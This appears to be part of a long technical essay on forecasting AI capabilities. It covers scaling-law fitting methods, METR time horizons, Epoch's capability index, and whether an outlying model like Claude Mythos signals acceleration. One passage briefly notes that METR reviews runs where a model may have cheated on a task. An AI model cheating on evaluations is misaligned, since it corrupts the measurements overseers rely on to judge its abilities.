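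Repeating only the evaluation tells us much less. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) evaluated one vision-language model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. These repeats leave out the choice of questions, which the paper describes as the largest source of uncertainty.

### How well do fitted curves predict scores?

In the two-step ladder described earlier, only the second step, from loss to accuracy, uses least squares. Heineman and colleagues, who follow the same method, report that the first step uses a Huber penalty. Bhagia and colleagues averaged scores over five neighboring checkpoints and dropped the first 10% of each run to reduce noise in the second fit. The roughly 1,400 checkpoints in that fit came from only 16 runs, so they contain far less information than 1,400 separate models would.

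The next table compares the forecast errors with the sampling error of the 7-billion-parameter model's score. CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and PIQA test everyday knowledge, and ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA test science.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sampling standard error | Forecast error, 7 billion | Forecast error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
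| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.4 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

For MMLU, PIQA and Social IQa, the errors are about as small as the sampling error allows. The two ARC benchmarks account for about 60% of the total error, and their errors are 7 to 14 times the sampling error. Noise in the large models' scores can't explain errors that large.

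Averaging over benchmarks makes prediction easier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, modeled the average error rate on 17 tasks as

error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the model's loss on general text and ε, k and γ are constants. They fitted both this curve and the scaling law for L by least squares. With small runs that used a twentieth of the compute, they predicted the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 point. If the tasks' errors were independent and equally large, averaging 17 of them would reduce the noise by a factor of about four. Gadre and colleagues had also picked tasks on which at least one small model scored 10 points above chance, and they found single tasks harder to predict.

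Neither method works when the models come from different developers, because the same compute yields different amounts of capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by predicting a difficult benchmark from simpler ones instead of from compute. It uses principal component analysis to combine the benchmark scores of 77 models in 21 families into a few general measures. Three measures captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone nearly 80%. Within a family, the first measure rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). The scaling law sets the logit of a model's error rate on the difficult benchmark equal to a weighted sum of these measures.

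Ruan and colleagues report that a law fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. However, principal component analysis is a least-squares method, since it chooses the combinations of benchmark scores that leave the smallest squared residuals. A few models with inflated scores on one benchmark could therefore distort the measures it produces, before the final regression is fitted.

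### Noise or the wrong curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks for which Gadre and colleagues had results. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough for a straight line to fit after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: tasks where larger models did worse, tasks where scores rose and then fell, tasks where scores suddenly jumped, tasks with very noisy scores, and tasks with no visible trend.

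The first three patterns are problems with the curve, and noise is clearly the problem only for the very noisy tasks. A robust penalty can't make a straight line describe a score that rises and then falls. An S-shaped curve can describe a sudden jump, but runs from before the jump contain little information about when it will come.

A missing trend can have either cause. In a separate set of models, Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because the models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared among Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses. With the same noise and number of models, halving that range doubles the standard error of the slope, so noise can easily hide a real trend.

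The 39% figure also depends on how researchers run the test. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out Social IQa because one version of the software marked the wrong answers as correct, an error no regression method would have fixed.

Bhagia and colleagues' errors on ARC-Challenge also come mostly from the curves. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they predicted an accuracy 10.4 points too low. Their second step, which predicts accuracy from loss, would have been 4.7 points too low even with the actual loss. The other 5.7 points came from their first step, which predicted a loss 7% too high. Using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on correct answers cut the error to 0.9 points, though the benchmark scores and their noise were the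 same. On HellaSwag, the same change raised the error from 1.2 points to 3.7, so neither kind of loss is always better.

Some evidence suggests that noise matters too. Heineman and colleagues forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 benchmarks and compared each error with how much the score varied across the model's last 30 checkpoints. Noisier benchmarks had larger errors, but noise accounted for only 43% of the differences in error between benchmarks. That figure may overstate the effect of noise, because error and noise are both percentages of the model's score, so a low score increases both.

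### A likelihood for right and wrong answers

Since a score is a count of correct answers, the natural alternative to least squares is a binomial likelihood. If a model answers k of n questions correctly and the curve predicts a share p, the fit maximizes the sum over models of

k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)

When a plain logistic curve is fitted by binomial likelihood, each model's log-likelihood has a gradient of k − np with respect to the fitted logit, where k is the number of correct answers out of n questions and p is the accuracy the curve predicts. If the curve predicts 97% and a model gets all 100 questions right, the gradient is 3, the same as for a model that gets 53 right when the curve predicts 50. A perfect score therefore needs no special treatment, and scores near 0% or 100% automatically get the right weight for their sampling error.

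This likelihood is not robust, though, because a model's pull on the fit keeps growing with its residual, up to a maximum of n. The penalty for wrong answers can also be very large if the curve comes too close to 100%. If the curve predicts 99.9% and a model misses 10 of 100 questions, those ten answers alone lower the log-likelihood by 69. A few wrongly marked questions could cause such misses, so letting the curve level off a little below 100% is safer. For multiple-choice tests, the curve should also start at the score expected from guessing.

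A more common problem is that models differ for reasons other than sampling error, such as their seeds or training data. The binomial likelihood ignores this and becomes overconfident when there are many questions. A simple correction is to weight each score by

1/(s² + p(1 − p)/n)

where s is the standard deviation from all other causes. Suppose s is 2 points and the scores are near 50%. Weighting by question count alone would give a score from 14,000 questions 140 times the weight of one from 100, but the corrected weight is only 7 times as large.

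Weighting scores by the number of questions affects the fitted curve only when that number varies, for instance when a fit combines several benchmarks. When every model takes the same test, the choice between a binomial likelihood and least squares depends mostly on how close the scores are to 0 or 100%. Between 30% and 70%, the sampling variance changes by less than a fifth, so the two methods will usually give similar curves.

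### Averaging checkpoints and changing the measure

Heineman and colleagues forecast the loss on correct answers, in bits per byte of text, for 30 benchmarks. Averaging the last few checkpoints of each small model in their ladder improved the forecasts for 20 of them. The error fell from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K but rose from 7.7% to 8.9% on HumanEval. For the average of all 30 benchmarks, it fell from 1.03% to 0.86%.

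Averaging scores across checkpoints can't remove the error from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. A single bad checkpoint can also distort the average. If one of five scores is 28 points too low, the average is 5.6 points too low, while the median hardly changes. Using the median is therefore a simple safeguard when such drops are possible.

Switching from accuracy to the loss on correct answers often helps more. In Heineman and colleagues' tests, it lowered the forecast error for 73% of benchmarks. On GSM8K, the error fell from 38.6% to 5.9%, because small models solve so few of the problems that their accuracy contains little information. But on SQuAD, a reading test, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. To forecast accuracy, a developer still has to convert the predicted loss, which adds more error.

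### The best score attainable at a given compute

All of these methods estimate a typical score, but a developer planning a model may want to know what a very good team could achieve with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this using quantile regression in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones for publicly available models, most of which were fine-tuned from a smaller number of base models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at any given compute.

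Quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss. For a residual r and a chosen quantile τ, the loss is

τr if r is positive, and (1 − τ)|r| if r is negative

At τ = 0.5, this loss is half the absolute residual, so the fit is LAD and estimates the median. At τ = 0.98, the loss weights residuals above the curve 49 times as heavily as those below, so the fitted curve has about 2% of the models above it and estimates the 98th percentile. If the median score at some level of compute is 40% and the 98th percentile is 60%, the two curves should differ by 20 points there, and more data will not close the gap.

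Like LAD, the method limits the effect of an extreme score. Zhang and colleagues describe one fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter model that scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but suggest that such isolated results can reflect leaked test questions or overfitting to the benchmark. A curve through the highest scores would jump by 47 points there. With a 98th-percentile curve, the model is one of the 2% that may lie above the curve, and how far above it lies does not affect the fit.

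That protection fails if more than about 2% of the models have inflated scores, because they then pull the curve upward. LAD can tolerate far more inflated scores. The 98th percentile is also harder to estimate than the median, and with normally distributed scores it takes about five times as many models to reach the same precision. With fewer than 50 models at one level of compute, the estimate there is the highest score unless models at other levels help determine the curve. Quantile regression at the 98th percentile therefore suits a collection of thousands of models, but not a training ladder of 16.

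Sampling error also creates a bias. Suppose the models' true scores at some level of compute have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%. The true 98th percentile is then 10.3 points above the median. A test with 100 questions adds independent errors of about 5 points, which widens the spread and puts the observed 98th percentile 14.5 points above the median. The curve would be about 4 points too high because the top scores are partly due to luck. With 1,000 questions, it would be only 0.5 points too high. Symmetric errors like these don't shift a median.

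Another way to estimate the best attainable result is to keep only the runs that no other run has beaten with the same or less compute. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fits its scaling laws this way, for models that make predictions from tables of data. This is reasonable when one team controls the whole search. In a public collection, the highest score tends to rise with the number of models people train, whereas a quantile does not. If the scatter is normally distributed, the best of 10 models is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

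Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a weak test, since a curve drawn above every model would also be off by only 2 points. The pinball loss is more informative because it penalizes a curve for being needlessly high. On the new models, it was 21% lower for the S-shaped curves than for a single limit that ignored compute. The tests covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show how well the curves extrapolate to larger models. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve, because the best attainable score at a given compute was rising.

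## Should a capability trend discount an outlying model?

When a forecaster fits capability against release date, the newest model often matters most. If it lies far above the line, a robust fit discounts it, whether its score is a fluke or the first sign of faster progress. One point can't show whether a trend has changed, so it is better to check the measurement, keep the model in the data, and publish the forecast with and without it.

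### How the two main trends are built

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in units of human time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, as timed on skilled people, that a model completes half the time. METR fits a logistic regression for each model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

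Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With α = 6.3 and β = 0.7, for example, the 50% horizon is 512 minutes, or about 8.5 hours, and the 80% horizon is about 130 minutes.

A second regression uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the first regression does not use release dates, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping the tasks and runs.

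The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks instead. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts a score of

1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Epoch estimates all these constants together by least squares. Forecasters can then use the index to compare models that took different tests, but its points have no direct meaning. They often convert a model's gap from the trend into time by dividing it by the trend's slope. If the index rises by 1 point a month, a model 7 points above the line is seven months ahead.

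### The latest figures

In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. Its previous estimate for the later period was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

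The doubling time is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

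### One, two and three models above the line

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and at first each has twice the horizon of the one before. We have ten models and want to forecast model 13, which is due a year after model 10. Now suppose the growth rate doubles, so that each new model has four times the horizon of the one before. If the change starts with model 10, that model is 1 doubling above the old trend. If it starts with model 9, the last two models are 1 and 2 doublings above, and if it starts with model 8, the last three are 1, 2 and 3 above.

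The comparison includes the Theil-Sen line, a robust method popular for trends. Its slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, and its intercept is the median of the values left after subtracting the slope times the date from each point's value. The table shows each forecast for model 13, in doublings above the old trend. The second-to-last column gives the correct answer if the gap stays fixed after model 10, and the last column gives it if the faster growth continues.

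| Models above the old line | Least squares | LAD | Theil-Sen | Gap stays fixed | Faster growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Last two | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Last three | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 3 | 6 |

We can check the least-squares column by numbering the models 1 to 10. Their average is then 5.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5. With one model above, the average gap is 0.1 and the extra slope is 4.5/82.5. Model 13 is 7.5 steps from the average, so the forecast is 0.1 + 7.5 × 4.5/82.5, or 0.51.

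Theil-Sen takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Ten points make 45 pairs, so the median is the 23rd smallest slope. With two models above the line, 28 pairs contain only old models and have no extra slope, so the median is still zero. With three models above the line, only 21 pairs have no extra slope. The next two slopes are 1/7 and 1/6, so the median becomes 1/6. The median intercept is −5/12, which gives 13/6 − 5/12 = 1.75.

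The LAD fit also moves off the old line at the third model. The old line then has a total absolute residual of 6, compared with 5 for a line that crosses it at model 3 and passes through model 8. The new line gains a fifth of a doubling per step, or 2 doublings by model 13.

Both robust methods therefore ignore the first two models of a real acceleration, and would do so even if each were ten times as far above the line. If models arrive four months apart, the fitted trend won't reflect the acceleration until at least the third model, eight months after the first.

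Least squares reacts slightly sooner than LAD. If model 10 is a fluke, least squares is half a doubling too high and LAD is exactly right. If growth has really doubled, least squares is 3.5 doublings too low and LAD is 4 too low. The choice of penalty matters far less here than deciding whether the trend has changed, because a single straight line can't describe a change of slope.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

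Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The company keeps its own version of Epoch's index, which includes many internal benchmarks. It fitted a line to the scores of eight of its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic tests for acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means the trend has steepened. But when the later segment has only a few models, the newest largely determines the ratio. Mythos Preview also scored above the difficulty level of most of the benchmarks, which made its position on the index more uncertain.

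There were good reasons to suspect a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute than the trend would imply, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the score. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the model was not a break in the trend given its size and the time since the last release, though the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 points above the old line, but it was not Anthropic's most capable model, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the frontier was moving.

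A forecaster in April should have kept the central estimate of the growth rate nearly unchanged, widened the forecast's upper range, and accepted that the frontier had probably moved up. It would have been a mistake to delete the point or to set a new slope from it alone.

Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, used the relation between capability scores and METR horizons in 14 earlier models to predict a horizon of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results in May, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The result therefore could not show whether the model was slightly or far above Donahue's forecast.

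### What the evidence showed in June

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the two models come from different developers, their lead is harder to dismiss as one company's mistake, but LAD and Theil-Sen would still ignore both models in the ten-model example.

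Part of the earlier disagreement came from a mislabeled point. Some benchmark results were for an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to outside organizations in April was much stronger. This error can be corrected by checking which version each result came from, but not by any regression method.

Robust methods can also hide a real gain. Much of the jump came from four sources, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two new tests hard enough to separate the best models. Several older benchmarks were nearly saturated, so Mythos Preview could not beat GPT-5.5 by much on them. A method that gave less weight to the benchmarks with the largest jumps would have discounted some of the most informative ones.

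The evidence was weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Companies using Mythos Preview reported many more vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search. Epoch AI concluded that the spending could explain much of the rise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

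Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, was only modestly better at cyber tasks. Two months of ordinary progress would also produce a modest gain, so this did not show that the lead had disappeared. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. However, METR could not use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the results were also consistent with a larger one.

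By June, a forecaster should have raised the estimate for exploit development by several months, but still had little basis for predicting a steeper slope or applying the seven-month lead to AI capability in general.

### What later models showed

Later models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information to examine Anthropic's progress. It found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

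Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but they can run some simple tests on the published graph. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refitted the graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data well. Starting the change ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69.

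The most useful version leaves out the Mythos models. The recent slope for the remaining models was still steep, at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 among the Mythos models, so the evidence for acceleration no longer depended on the original outlier. It was not conclusive, because the smaller models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos, and dprkay notes that the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise. By November a forecaster should have treated faster growth as the more likely explanation while still allowing for a jump followed by slower growth.

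### When is it right to discount the point?

Capability data contain errors. METR has people review runs in which a model may have cheated on a task, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Its list of models is also incomplete, with no published horizons as of May for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If evaluators or developers tend to publish striking results first, the trend will be too steep, and a robust fit will help only if the data include enough ordinary models to outweigh the striking ones.

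The newest measurements are often the noisiest. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon two and a half months earlier, so a doubling time between 131 and 196 days would have predicted 6.5 to 7.5 hours, which is within that interval. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also found that the model was slightly above the trend at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%.

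A wide interval is a good reason to give a measurement less weight, whether the measurement is above or below the trend line. A robust penalty depends only on the distance from the line, so it would discount even a precise measurement of a real advance.

The choice of scale can also create an apparent jump. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so claims about big leaps or acceleration depend on the scale. A forecaster can still predict horizons or index points, but should check whether the outlier is still an outlier on another reasonable scale.

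The strongest reason to keep the point is the harm from missing an acceleration. Suppose after one high result we give a 50% chance that it is a fluke, 30% that the gap will stay fixed, and 20% that faster growth will continue. In the ten-model example, these outcomes are 0, 1 and 4 doublings above the old trend. If underestimating by one doubling is nine times as bad as overestimating by one, the best single forecast is the 90th percentile, which is 4 doublings. A company deciding when to prepare security measures might reasonably plan for that outcome while expecting something lower.

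### Letting the growth rate change

A piecewise trend allows one or more changes of slope. Epoch AI has compared several trend shapes, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one break, and curves that accelerate smoothly. To decide whether to include the break, it uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs closeness of fit against the number of constants.

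With ten points, a break adds two constants (its date and the change of slope), so it must cut the sum of squared residuals by at least 37% to lower the BIC. Even if the data contain no break, adding one would typically cut the sum by about a quarter, and often more, because the fit can search for the best date. With so few points, the test can therefore find a break that doesn't exist.

The new slope is also very uncertain. If we extend the line through models 9 and 10 to model 13, the forecast is four times model 10's value minus three times model 9's. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings would give this forecast a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, compared with 0.44 for least squares on all ten models. A piecewise forecast needs several models after the break to be precise enough to use.

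A more gradual approach lets the growth rate drift. After each release, we use part of the forecast error (the result minus the forecast) to update both the level and the growth rate. Suppose we add half of each error to the level and a fifth to the growth per step. After one model 1 doubling above the old line, the forecast for model 13 is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1 doublings above it. With two models above the line, the forecast rises to 2.7 doublings, and with three it rises to 4.5. This method responds faster than least squares without assuming at once that the growth rate has doubled.

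The two fractions should depend on how noisy the measurements are and how much the growth rate has varied before. A few models are too little data to estimate either one well, so a forecaster should show the results for several values of the fractions. Publishing the forecast with and without the newest model is simpler and shows how much that model changes the forecast.

### How past forecasts turned out

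In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours. In March, after seeing the uncertain 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She also relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time and that other AI agents had completed large programming projects.

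The November figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, is between Cotra's two estimates. Another six weeks of growth at the reported rate would bring it to about 52 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between and a newer model may have a longer horizon. It suggests Cotra was right to raise her forecast after the outlying result but probably raised it too far.

The choice of period made a large difference. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the long-run doubling time of 196 days predicts 18 hours a year later. METR's older estimate for the period since 2023 predicts 23 hours, and its January 2026 estimate for the same period predicts 35 hours. The last prediction was the closest, although the estimate behind it gave no special weight to the newest model.

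Accurate forecasts of METR's measure may still be poor forecasts of useful work. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models did worse on tasks that required judgment, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A robust fit would not remove this gap, because the gap comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and the companies' own work.
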